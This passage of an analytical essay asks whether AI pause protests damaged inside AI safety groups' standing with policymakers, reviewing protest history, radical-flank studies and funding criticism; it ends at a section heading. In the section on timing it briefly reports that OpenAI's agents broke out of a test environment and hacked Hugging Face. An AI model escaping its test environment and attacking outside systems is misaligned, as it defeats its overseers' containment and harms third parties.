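# Did AI pause protests damage inside AI safety groups' standing with policymakers?

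## Insiders, protesters and the feared loss of standing

AI safety is the field of research and policy concerned with preventing advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, including human extinction. After ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022, people in the field began to press governments for action. Some briefed legislators, helped draft bills, placed staff in government offices and published research. Others protested outside AI companies and ministries to demand a pause, a temporary halt to developing the most powerful systems. PauseAI, the best-known protest organisation, began in May 2023 with five people in Brussels. By 2026, pause protests drew hundreds of people in London and San Francisco.

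Some people who favoured working quietly with policymakers feared that the protesters would damage their standing, meaning policymakers' willingness to meet a group, believe it, appoint its people and act on its advice. It is hard to tell whether this happened, because safety advocates faced other criticism in the same years. Critics attacked their funding, much of which came from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by reasoning and evidence. Critics also attacked their predictions of extinction, calling lobbyists and marchers alike "doomers", and their lab ties, which are the money, jobs and personal links that connect safety advocates to AI companies such as Anthropic. Any of these criticisms could have lowered an official's opinion of a safety lobbyist even without the protests.

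### Two ways of working

Inside groups are AI safety organisations that work through research, briefings, staffing and lobbying rather than demonstrations. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices and federal agencies. The Center for AI Safety publishes research and has a lobbying arm. The Future of Life Institute also lobbies, and in March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their largest systems for six months.

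Protest groups demonstrate in public for a pause or a halt. PauseAI's *About Us* traces the group's origin to Utrecht, where Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold because he was worried about existential risk. The group wants to pause frontier development, the work on the most capable models, until developers can prove it safe and it is under democratic control. It describes its mission as building a worldwide constituency large enough to generate the political will for a pause. Stop AI, a smaller Californian group, wants a permanent halt and has deliberately broken the law to press for it.

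Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, started with a narrower demand, that the head of every major laboratory publicly commit to pausing if all the others credibly do the same. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) quotes this demand from the group's website. By July 2026 the group was also calling for an international agreement that would cover China, leave existing systems in use and move researchers towards safety and narrower applications, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*.

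Insiders and protesters are easier to tell apart by their methods than by their demands. The Future of Life Institute asked for a pause without marching. PauseAI marches but also holds events inside institutions. PauseAI (2026) announced a rally outside the European Parliament for 23 February 2026, to follow a conference it was holding inside the building the same day. An official who groups pause campaigners with safety lobbyists is therefore not always mistaken, since the two may well agree on the problem and sometimes on the remedy.

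### The protests and their crowds

For three years the protests were small. In *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, a 2023 report for Politico, Volpicelli counted five people outside Microsoft's lobbying office. A year later PauseAI held protests in 14 cities, and about 20 people attended the one in London, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). An organiser of the group's American branch said its San Francisco protests usually drew 25 to 40 people, a number that had stayed roughly constant over time.

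The protests grew in 2026, and estimates of their size differed. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that the London march in February peaked at 300 people. Pull the Plug, a new British group that organised the march with PauseAI, claimed 500 over the whole day, including an indoor assembly afterwards. Yeni Şafak, carrying a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu, put the march at "more than 300". The figure for the San Francisco protest in March comes from its organiser. For the July protest there, the press gave two totals, one nearly double the other, and *Hundreds protest at Open AI, Anthropic offices in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) gives only "hundreds".

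The later American events drew smaller crowds. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported dozens of marchers in September. In October the "Freeze AI Now" walkout spread over 50 cities and campuses, but KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reported only about two dozen people outside OpenAI. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists had launched in August, organised the walkout.

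| Date | Place and organiser | Crowd | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Brussels, Microsoft's office; PauseAI | 5 | Volpicelli |
| 13 May 2024 | London, science ministry; PauseAI | about 20 | ReadWrite |
| February 2026 | London; Pull the Plug and PauseAI | about 300 at peak; 500 over the day | Transformer; Pull the Plug |
| March 2026 | San Francisco; Stop the AI Race | nearly 200 | Trazzi, the organiser |
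| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco; Stop the AI Race | over 200; about 400 | San Francisco Chronicle, in Hindustan Times; Financial Express |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco; Stop the AI Race | dozens | Africanews |
| 20 October 2026 | 50 US cities and campuses; Irreplaceable | about two dozen in San Francisco; no national total | KQED |
| November 2026 | London; PauseAI UK | "hundreds" | Anadolu, in Yeni Şafak |

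As the protests grew, their message became less focused. At the February march in London, Transformer met illustrators angry about the use of their work and people worried about how much water data centres consume, alongside others who feared extinction. Protesters at the October rally in San Francisco also carried signs against data centres. The five people who protested in Brussels had focused only on AI safety, but an official who watched the 2026 London march could have taken it for a protest against big technology companies in general, and might never have connected it with the researcher who briefed him on model testing.

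### What people feared

The fear appears mostly in online arguments among people who already took AI risk seriously. One critic of PauseAI's small demonstrations wrote that most people would first encounter the subject through "those crazy fringe protestors", which would sabotage every later attempt to persuade them. According to another comment in the same exchange, AI companies would reinforce this impression by paying for press coverage that tied PauseAI to vandalism and violence. Elsewhere a sceptic said that anyone who blockaded an AI company's office while talking about extinction would look like "a doomsayer caricature".

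All three comments concern passers-by, the public and newspaper readers. The worry about policymakers comes second-hand, from an organiser of the American protests who thought it mistaken. People had told the organiser many times since April 2023 that anything done in the name of AI safety would reflect on everyone in the field. Their most common worry was that AI companies would stop cooperating with safety researchers. Others feared that "uncouth advocates" would upset relationships in Washington. Nobody has documented how common the worry about policymakers was among inside groups. First-hand statements are scarce, but that does not mean the worry was rare, since people who depend on discreet relationships have little reason to discuss them on a public forum.

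The organiser replied that the danger had been greater when few people had heard of AI risk, and would shrink as more people formed their own opinions. If so, the damage should be easiest to find in 2023. The organiser also thought that radical campaigners can make moderate ones more welcome, as in animal advocacy, a claim that researchers have tested. When a sceptic pressed for data, the organiser conceded that historical cases have too many uncontrolled variables to establish causation, but still called it baseless to suppose that protests would backfire. The sceptic admitted that his own model was based on intuition.

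The remark about the caricature also combines two complaints, one about the protesters' method, the blockade, and one about their talk of extinction. Inside groups talk about extinction too, and the Center for AI Safety published a statement in 2023 that named it as a risk. If officials are put off by talk of extinction, telling protesters to stop will not help lobbyists who make the same prediction.

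People who fear that protests damage insiders' standing often also hold a separate, milder opinion, that most progress has come from insiders' work. Around the end of 2024, an AI policy grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, a large funder renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, argued that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks had come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. His examples included government AI safety institutes, export controls on chips and AI companies' safety policies. He did not mention protests, and he encouraged people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to say so loudly and repeatedly, because he saw a lack of political will as the greatest barrier to action. Someone could agree with all of this and think the protests harmless or pointless.

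### Four links from a march to a lost meeting

The feared harm is a spillover, a change in one group's standing caused by another group's actions. When a movement's radical part helps or hurts its moderate part, social scientists call this a positive or negative radical flank effect. For a pause protest to hurt an inside group in this way, four things have to happen, and each would leave different evidence.

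*Officials notice the protest.* If they did, they would mention it in speeches, hearings or letters, or their staff would remember it. The protesters tried to be noticed. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) quotes PauseAI's aim of convincing "the few powerful individuals (ministers)" before the Seoul summit on AI, and the San Francisco marchers of September 2026 finished at City Hall with demands for the mayor and the Board of Supervisors. But this doesn't prove that officials noticed. Crowd size is also a poor guide to whether they did, since five people were enough to get an article in Politico, which people in the Brussels institutions read.

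*Officials may lump protesters and inside groups together.* An official might mention PauseAI and the Center for AI Safety together, or ask a visiting researcher to answer for the protesters outside. Calling both groups "doomers" is weaker evidence, because their shared prediction of extinction could explain the label without any protest. Evidence against lumping would be an official who refuses to meet the protesters but meets the lobbyists, or who finds the lobbyists sensible compared with the protesters.

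*Officials think less of the inside groups as a result.* The clearest evidence would be an official saying that he lost respect for a group because of a demonstration. A colder tone toward the group after a protest would be weaker evidence. Even an official who doesn't distinguish the inside groups from the protesters may not think less of them, because he may see the protesters as voters.

*The groups lose meetings, posts or bills.* Lobbying disclosures, official diaries, appointment records and roll calls show some of these losses. They are hard to attribute to the protests, because most bills fail and most people who want a government post do not get one. A loss is evidence of the feared damage only if the group would have kept the meeting, the post or the votes without the protests.

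The whole chain can be improbable even if each of its four links is plausible, because the chain's probability is the product of the links' probabilities, each given that the earlier links held. To take an invented figure, if each link had a 70 per cent chance, the chain would hold about 24 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24).

A protest can also harm an inside group without lowering anyone's opinion of it. An official can privately think highly of a safety researcher and still cancel a meeting because a colleague or donor would mock him for attending. An opponent of regulation can use footage of a protest to attack an inside group while knowing that the group had no part in it.

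### Marches, lawbreaking and violence

"Protest" covers very different kinds of conduct, and harm from one kind is weak evidence of harm from the others. Most of the events in the table were lawful marches or rallies. PauseAI's leaders told reporters in 2024 that their methods were moderate, that they would never condone violence and that they did not want a movement outside the law. But members used the group's chat server to discuss sit-ins, according to ReadWrite, citing Wired.

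Deliberate lawbreaking, such as Stop AI's, is a separate matter, but some other conduct comes close to it. Pull the Plug calls itself non-violent in *Let People Control AI*, which also advertises a march for 5 December 2026, but it favours direct action. *Pull the plug*, Formosa Deportiva's reprint of a Guardian report of October 2026, describes members who unfurled a banner at a technology industry dinner in London and shouted until someone wrestled them out of the door.

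The main case of violence that no group organised is the firebombing of the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. If officials turned against safety advocates after the firebombing, that would not show that a lawful march in San Francisco had done any damage. The march would be relevant only if officials believed that the protest groups had stirred up the attacker. The practical lessons also differ, because an inside group can ask PauseAI to call off a rally but has no such influence over an attacker it doesn't know.

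### What a critic's reasons can prove

Much of the available evidence consists of critics explaining why they distrust AI safety groups. These explanations are useful but cannot settle whether the protests did damage, because critics may not give their real reasons. A politician who opposes regulation because it would cost companies in his state money has good reason to give a different explanation in public, and he will choose one that persuades his audience. He may criticize billionaires' donations to one audience and hysterical protesters to another, but he would oppose the bill even if there had been no protests. A critic's choice to cite the protests, or to cite effective altruist money instead, therefore does not show whether the protests influenced him.

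Officials' silence about the protests is ambiguous too. They seldom explain why they didn't grant a meeting. A legislator may think it unwise to mock peaceful demonstrators, some of whom vote in his district, and attack a funder instead. A protest may also have affected what he associates with the word "doomer" without his remembering the source.

Still, silence about harm from the protests is some evidence against it when the person had reason to speak. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely the silence would be if the protests had done no harm than if they had. A busy staffer is about equally likely to leave an email unanswered either way, so his silence is almost no evidence. A hostile critic who publishes a long list of everything discreditable about AI safety would probably include the protests if he thought they discredited inside groups, so their absence from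 the list is modest evidence that he did not think so.

Timing sometimes helps show whether the protests led to attacks on inside groups. PauseAI held its first protest on 23 May 2023, so its protests can't have caused earlier attacks, and if a critic repeated one of those attacks in the same words in 2025, the protests are unlikely to have prompted it. Timing is much less useful for 2026, because the same events drove both protests and official interest. Formosa Deportiva reported that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Sign-ups reached 681 in the week when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The same news gave legislators a reason to call in safety experts, so if an inside group won more meetings that autumn, the marches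 may have helped, hurt or made no difference.

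## What research on radical flanks predicts

Social scientists have studied how radical groups affect moderate ones since the 1980s, mostly in the civil rights, animal rights and climate movements. They have found that radicals help moderates more often than they harm them, but the benefit is small, and most of the evidence concerns members of the public or donors. A few researchers have studied how politicians respond to protests, but they asked about the issue or the protesters, not whether the politician would still meet a lobbyist working on the same problem.

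### Contrast and contamination

Radicals can help moderates through contrast. Someone who has just watched activists block a road may find an organisation that writes reports more reasonable than before. Radicals can also hurt moderates through contamination, which psychologists call assimilation. Observers see a single movement and blame all of it for what its radicals did. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes this as guilt by association.

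Both mechanisms depend on whether officials connect the protesters with the researchers. An official who sees no connection between a march and a safety researcher has no reason to blame the researcher for the march or to think better of him for seeming calmer than the marchers. If the official sees them as part of the same movement, he may do either or both.

### Donations to civil rights groups

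Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", looked for it in the finances of civil rights organisations. His 1984 article covers 1957 to 1970 and, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022), tracks donations to the seven major organisations. He used the same test in a later book. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, explains that Haines counted "exogenous income", meaning money from outside the movement, including from churches, unions, foundations, companies, government and individuals. If white donors had wanted to punish the movement for its radicals, the moderates' outside income should have fallen.

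White donors gave more to moderate organisations such as the NAACP as more radical ones became active, according to a summary by Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest. Haines, in *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, argues more broadly that growing black radicalism added to the successes of mainstream organisations.

Radicalism and donations could have risen together for some other reason, such as years of news about segregation. The influence may also have run the other way. Simpson and colleagues point out that a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is winning the public's attention, which would make the radicals look like the cause of a success that came first. Income would be an even worse measure for AI safety. Much of the inside groups' money comes from effective altruist donors who already agree with them, so a rise in donations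 would be little evidence of what Senate staffers think.

### Experiments on the public

Experiments avoid the problem of timing because researchers randomly assign who hears about which protest. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six such experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property, whether they were animal rights, anti-Trump or anti-abortion activists. In the last three experiments, participants judged such actions immoral, felt less connected to the movement and then identified with it less.

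People often cite this result as an argument against disruptive protest, and it is a good one if the question is whether disruption makes the protesters popular. It does not settle how their disruption affects a separate, quieter organisation. Two of the same researchers, Willer and Feinberg, studied that question with Simpson and got a more encouraging answer.

Simpson and colleagues had each participant read about two activist groups. They varied the first group's tactics and demands separately, which gave four versions, and described the second, moderate group the same way to everyone. In the animal rights experiment, the first group either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and doused meat trucks with blood and entrails. It wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to the use of animals. In the climate experiment, the radical versions of the first group damaged fossil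 fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars, demanded an end to all fossil fuels within a year, or did both.

Radical tactics by one group raised support for a moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.31 to 73.15 on a hundred-point scale in the climate experiment. Each difference is about 0.14 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 56 per cent of the people who had read about radical tactics would rate the moderates above the average given by those who had not. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent. Radical demands on their own made no detectable difference to support for the moderates in either experiment, although they badly hurt support for the group that made them.

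The distinction between tactics and demands matters for AI because PauseAI and Stop the AI Race mostly combine a radical demand with lawful tactics. The experiments suggest that this combination does little to help or harm a more moderate group. However, peaceful marches were the baseline and no participant read about the moderate group alone, so the results don't show whether a lawful march is better or worse for moderates than no march. The moderate groups in the experiments also held demonstrations, so they resemble PauseAI more than they resemble an organisation that places staff in congressional offices. The closest parallel in AI would be Stop AI's lawbreaking making PauseAI look reasonable.

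The researchers also concede that their set-up made participants more likely to contrast the two groups, since they met both within minutes. An official might hear about a blockade in the spring and meet a lobbyist in the autumn, when he remembers only that people worried about AI cause trouble. Even the climate experiment showed a slight sign that radical tactics can also hurt moderates. Part of the moderates' gain came from participants' belief that other people supported the moderates, and once the researchers accounted for this belief, the remaining effect of radical tactics was negative.

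Later experiments have given mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues used invented newspaper articles about two campaigns, one over catering at a British university and one against fracking in the United States. The radicals raised support for the moderates in the catering campaign. In the fracking campaign, the radicals lost support themselves, and people who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on work by Nylund and colleagues, who compared a placard rally with a blockade and spray paint. Study participants turned against the activists who had used the harsher methods, but the researchers found no evidence of damage to the wider climate movement.

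The largest experiment is evidence against the optimistic view of radical flanks. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, describes a preregistered test on a representative sample in France, where people read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. More extreme actions led to larger drops in support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies. Support for a moderate group did not increase. This does not show that the moderates lost support, but lower support for the policies would hurt a lobbyist trying to pass them.

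An Austrian experiment suggests one reason why results differ. In *They're going too far*, also a preprint, a moderate climate group gained from the presence of radicals when it publicly distanced itself from them, but not when it endorsed them. Simpson's moderates gained without commenting on the radicals, so distancing may not be necessary, but endorsement seems to remove the benefit.

| Study | Participants | Effect of radical tactics |
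|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | 3,399 in six experiments | Less support for the movement that used them |
| Simpson and colleagues | 1,116 and 1,656, United States | Slightly more support for a moderate group, about 0.14 standard deviations |
| Dasch and colleagues | 485, United Kingdom; 455, United States | More support for moderates in the first experiment; less for radicals in the second |
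| Nylund and colleagues, in Anthropocene Magazine | 178 Australian students; 511 UK adults | Less support for the activists; no evidence of harm to the movement |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001, France | Less support for the activists and for climate policies; no gain for a moderate group |
| *They’re going too far* | 1,407, Austria | More support for a moderate group, but only if it distanced itself |

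### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

The best-known test outside the laboratory concerns Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked the M25 motorway around London from 7 to 11 November 2022. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Simpson, a sociologist, also co-wrote the experiments on animal rights and climate. Social Change Lab, which ran the project, surveyed 1,741 people just before the blockade and reached 1,415 of them again in the two weeks after it. It asked them about Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate environmental organisation.

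The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth's goals rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) presents this rise as two million additional supporters and as proof of the radical flank effect. The fund pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has an interest in the result. The rise is also the weakest part of Social Change Lab's study, because COP27, the United Nations climate summit, opened on 6 November and received heavy news coverage in the same fortnight. Social Change Lab accepts that the summit could explain the overall rise.

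The better evidence comes from comparing respondents with one another. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil between the two surveys also warmed more to Friends of the Earth. Each additional point of awareness went with an increase of 0.14 points in identification with Friends of the Earth and 0.09 points in support for it. If coverage of the summit had changed their views, one might expect them to have become keener on climate policies too, but they did not. This is a reasonable argument, but people who read more environmental news will come across both organisations more often, and the survey also put the two side by side, which may have sharpened the contrast.

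In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) write that surveys around real events have supported the flank effect only "to a very small extent". From their own study of Just Stop Oil's three-year campaign, they conclude that it did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's net zero policies, although its effect on support for the climate movement is less clear. They also describe attempts by the government and right-leaning newspapers to tie Just Stop Oil to the Labour Party. Simpson and his co-authors had warned that such attempts could turn a positive flank effect negative by convincing people that radicals and moderates are one group.

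An AI protest affects opinion much less than Just Stop Oil's campaign did, because fewer people hear of it. In the second survey, 92 per cent of respondents had heard of Just Stop Oil, but support for a moderate group's goals rose by only about three points during the campaign, and the climate summit may explain part of that rise. A march of 200 people in San Francisco should move opinion by less. This argument is weaker for officials who work on technology, because they follow AI news more closely than the public does.

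### What moves politicians

Politicians have reasons to react to protests differently from survey respondents. They want to know how many voters care about an issue, and a protest gives them some evidence. *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) tested which features of a protest influence politicians. Belgian national and regional politicians watched staged television news reports about a demonstration over the treatment of asylum seekers. The reports varied in how worthy, united, numerous and committed the protesters appeared, four qualities that the sociologist Charles Tilly had thought decisive.

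The size and unity of a protest influenced the politicians most. A large crowd that agreed on its demands made politicians see the issue as more important, move closer to the protesters' position and feel more inclined to act. Worthiness, meaning how credible and respectable the protesters seemed, affected only the politicians' position, and commitment affected only how important they thought the issue was. The politicians' existing opinions still strongly influenced their responses.

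Pause protests do poorly on size and unity, the two qualities that counted most. The early crowds were tiny, and the larger ones of 2026 brought together people with several different causes. A politician who watched them would have little reason to change his mind about AI. He might also conclude that few voters care, which would make it harder for a lobbyist to persuade him that the public is worried. That would hurt inside groups even if he didn't find the protesters offensive or confuse them with the lobbyist.

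Leuschner (2024), *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, bears more directly on access. She described housing protests to 1,003 local politicians, including 64 mayors, and asked how they would respond. Peaceful protests made them most willing to listen, to meet the protesters and to raise the issue within their party. Large protests had a narrower effect, making politicians willing to discuss them with party colleagues but also to involve the police. Left-wing politicians were as ready to listen to squatters in an abandoned house as to peaceful demonstrators, apparently because they expected some of the squatters to be their own voters.

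This counts against the idea that protest itself puts politicians off. A peaceful protest seems to make them more likely to meet the protesters' own representatives. The experiment did not test whether an independent housing expert would have found it easier or harder to get an appointment afterwards. A town councillor with demonstrators outside his office is also in a very different position from a congressional aide in Washington who reads about a march in California.

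In *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest*, Walgrave and Vliegenthart tracked 25 issues in Belgium from 1993 to 2000 and found that the number and size of demonstrations affected how much attention an issue received in parliament, government and legislation. If protests draw officials' attention to AI in the same way, inside groups could benefit, because officials who have to deal with a new issue need someone to explain it.

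### The campaign against genetically modified crops

In 2023, a researcher studied the history of European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops to find lessons for the new AI protests. The researcher disclosed having joined several AI protests, spent 70 to 80 hours on the literature and surveyed six historians. The GM campaign is encouraging for protesters because European opinion turned sharply against the crops between 1996 and 1999, and the European Union approved no new ones from 1999 to 2002.

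The anti-GM movement's radical flank blocked ships and destroyed fields of experimental crops, often at night and in secret, while Friends of the Earth pressed supermarkets to stop selling GM food. The radicals still kept their ties to mainstream organisations, and the researcher found little sign of a backlash from policymakers over the blockades. Radical protest therefore does not inevitably damage moderate groups' standing as much as AI insiders fear, even when activists destroy property.

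The success of the anti-GM campaign alone cannot show much more than that. The researcher did not measure how officials' opinion of the moderate groups changed, and mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep were frightening the public in the same years. The campaigners also had Green party allies in several governments, and the researcher thought the lack of such allies was the main obstacle for AI protesters. The researcher also noted that nobody in the anti-GM movement had friends at the seed company Monsanto, whereas many people in AI safety work at or cooperate with the companies that protesters target. Disruptive protests could strain those relationships even if no official minded them.

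### From other movements to AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether AI protests change support for moderate AI groups among the public or officials. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by adapting the Belgian method. They could show legislative staff a news report about a pause march, a blockade or an unrelated event, then ask whether the staff would meet with a named research organisation. Waiting several weeks before asking would allow time for any contamination to appear.

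Until somebody does this, predictions about AI have to rest on how closely it resembles the movements already studied. Social Change Lab suspected that moderates benefit most in large movements, where people can easily tell the factions apart. AI safety is small, and its lobbyists and marchers both predict extinction and are both called "doomers", so protests are more likely to hurt the lobbyists' reputation than they were to hurt that of Friends of the Earth. But the protesters' tactics have mostly been lawful, and tactics caused the spillover in the experiments. Officials also know the inside groups better than survey participants can know an organisation from one paragraph, and a staffer who has read three useful memos from a researcher can judge him by those rather than by a stranger's placard.

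The studies predict that lawful marches will have a small effect on inside groups, but they do not establish whether it will help or hurt. They give more reason to worry about blockades and vandalism, especially if an inside group endorses them or an opponent links the group to them.

### How to compare meetings fairly

A small effect is hard to see in meeting records because many other things change the number of meetings. The usual remedy is to compare inside groups that officials link with the protesters to inside groups that they do not, over the same period. Suppose somebody counts the meetings that officials granted to each set of groups in the six months before a series of protests and the six months after. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this comparison.

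| Inside groups (invented figures) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked with protesters | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Not linked | 40 | 60 | +20 |

A simple before-and-after count for the linked groups shows ten more meetings, and a protester could cite it as proof that the marches opened doors. But the other groups gained twenty. Perhaps an AI system had caused a scandal that summer and every legislator wanted a briefing. If the linked groups would otherwise have gained as much as the rest, they would have had 60 meetings, so the link cost them ten:

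(50 − 40) − (60 − 40) = −10

The simple count can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose policymakers hold fewer meetings because of an election, and the linked groups fall from 40 meetings to 30 while the others fall from 40 to 25. An insider who looked only at the linked groups would blame the protests for the ten lost meetings, even though the other groups lost fifteen.

This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, works only if both sets of groups would have changed by the same amount without the protests. Counts from several earlier periods help to check this. If the linked groups were already falling behind before the protests began, the protests are a poor explanation for the gap.

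The difference of −10 in the table could also easily be due to chance. If meetings occurred independently of one another, the difference would have a standard error of about 14, the square root of the sum of all four counts (40 + 50 + 40 + 60 = 190). With ten times as many meetings in the same proportions, the difference would be −100 and the standard error about 44, which would be fairly convincing, but few inside groups hold hundreds of recorded meetings with officials in half a year.

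The comparison also fails if the protests affect the unlinked groups used as the baseline. If officials turned against everyone in AI safety equally, the figures for linked and unlinked groups would fall together, and the method would show no damage. Or an official with a fixed number of free hours might shift five meetings from linked groups to unlinked ones. The measured gap would then be ten meetings, although the linked groups had lost only five.

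The hardest part is deciding which groups count as linked to the protests. Anyone who decides afterwards will be tempted to call a group linked because it lost access. It is safer to sort them by something that happened before the first protest, such as the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause. But an official who dislikes a pause may hold the letter itself against the institute, and the comparison would count his dislike as damage from the protests. Separating the two would require groups that had called for a pause but that officials did not associate with the protests, and there may be very few of those.

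## Attacks on effective altruist funding

Critics' most detailed charge against AI safety groups is about funding. They say a few rich donors in effective altruism pay for think tanks, fellowships and advocacy groups. People funded by these donors take jobs in congressional offices and federal agencies, testify at hearings and write the memos that staffers read. A senator can then hear about extinction from his own aide, an expert witness and a nonprofit's open letter, and mistake these for three independent opinions when one donor may have paid for all three.

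Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they might have disagreed. A donor can produce agreement without anyone lying or taking orders, by funding people who already share his worry. When a think tank replies that donors have no say over its reports, that may be true, but it doesn't address how the donors chose whom to fund.

The charge that inside groups have too much access to officials also implies that their access is good. If the charge damaged their standing, it did so by making officials suspicious of people they were already listening to.

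### The Horizon fellows

Politico published the fullest version of this attack in October 2023, about five months after PauseAI's first protest. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* traced funding from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had in effect created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million that year for what became the first group of fellows.

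By the time of the article, Horizon was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate's work on AI rules, relied on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and each of these three senators had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require licences for AI companies, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees with power over AI bills.

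The fellowships cost less than Open Philanthropy's grants to research and advocacy groups. It had given $97 million in two grants to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, $15.5 million to the RAND Corporation in the spring of 2023 and $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety. In April 2023, the month of the first RAND grant, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott told contacts that he had shown a plan for licensing advanced AI to about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. In September he testified to a Senate panel about existential risk, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". These events fit the critics' charge, but their order doesn't show that the grant produced the plan, and RAND said that the money had no bearing on its recommendations.

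In the article, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and lost privacy, and that licensing would entrench companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest in letting a funder with links to those companies pay people who write laws about them. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

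Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its grantees did not share its fear of catastrophe. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that Horizon did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or steer them to particular offices. However, an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. This is some evidence of screening, but it is weak because the same document welcomed ideological diversity.

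The offices that employed the fellows did not disown them. Heinrich's spokesperson said that his office benefited from fellows' expertise, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time. Politicians have an obvious reason to defend their own staffing, but if the exposure of Horizon's funding had made the fellows an embarrassment, the offices could have ended the arrangement or, like Rounds's office, kept quiet about it.

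### What Washington researchers complained of

Politico returned to the subject around the turn of 2024 with *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article that drew on more than half a dozen sceptical researchers in AI and biosecurity. One called the spread of effective altruists through Washington "an epic infiltration". Another said that repetition of the message, which was "constantly in your face", had persuaded officials that existential risk was likely before anyone had asked whether it existed.

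These two spoke anonymously because they feared for their funding or expected retaliation from funders linked to effective altruism. Their fear supports the claim that the donors had power over the field. But because they are anonymous, readers can't find out whether they had lost grants to the people they criticized.

Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers, said on the record that during her time at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, her superiors pressed researchers to present issues as catastrophic to win money from Open Philanthropy. The centre answered that its work on large-scale biological threats began before Open Philanthropy's first grant to it. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said that focusing on catastrophes did not mean dismissing other research, and that people had called his organisation's pandemic work speculative until Covid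 arrived.

Much of the remaining criticism was social. Critics described effective altruists as young, white and privileged people who lived in group houses and behaved like converts. The article mentions a "pause" as one of several policies effective altruists wanted, alongside licensing and reporting rules, but it mentions no demonstrations. Only Samuel Hammond, an ally of effective altruism, complains of "activists", and he means its critics.

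Two legislators explained their doubts. Senator Cory Booker noted the technologists' lack of diversity and thought current harms were more urgent. Representative Ted Lieu spoke minutes after a Future of Life Institute researcher had lobbied him at a film screening on Capitol Hill. He believed that people who warned of extinction were sincere, but he wondered why so few of them asked him to regulate facial recognition.

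Politico left the protesters out of its exposé even though it knew about them, as its Brussels reporter had covered their first protest. But the exposé was about quiet influence, to which public protests had little relevance, so the omission is only weak evidence that Washington's sceptics did not care about the protesters.

### A billion dollars and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

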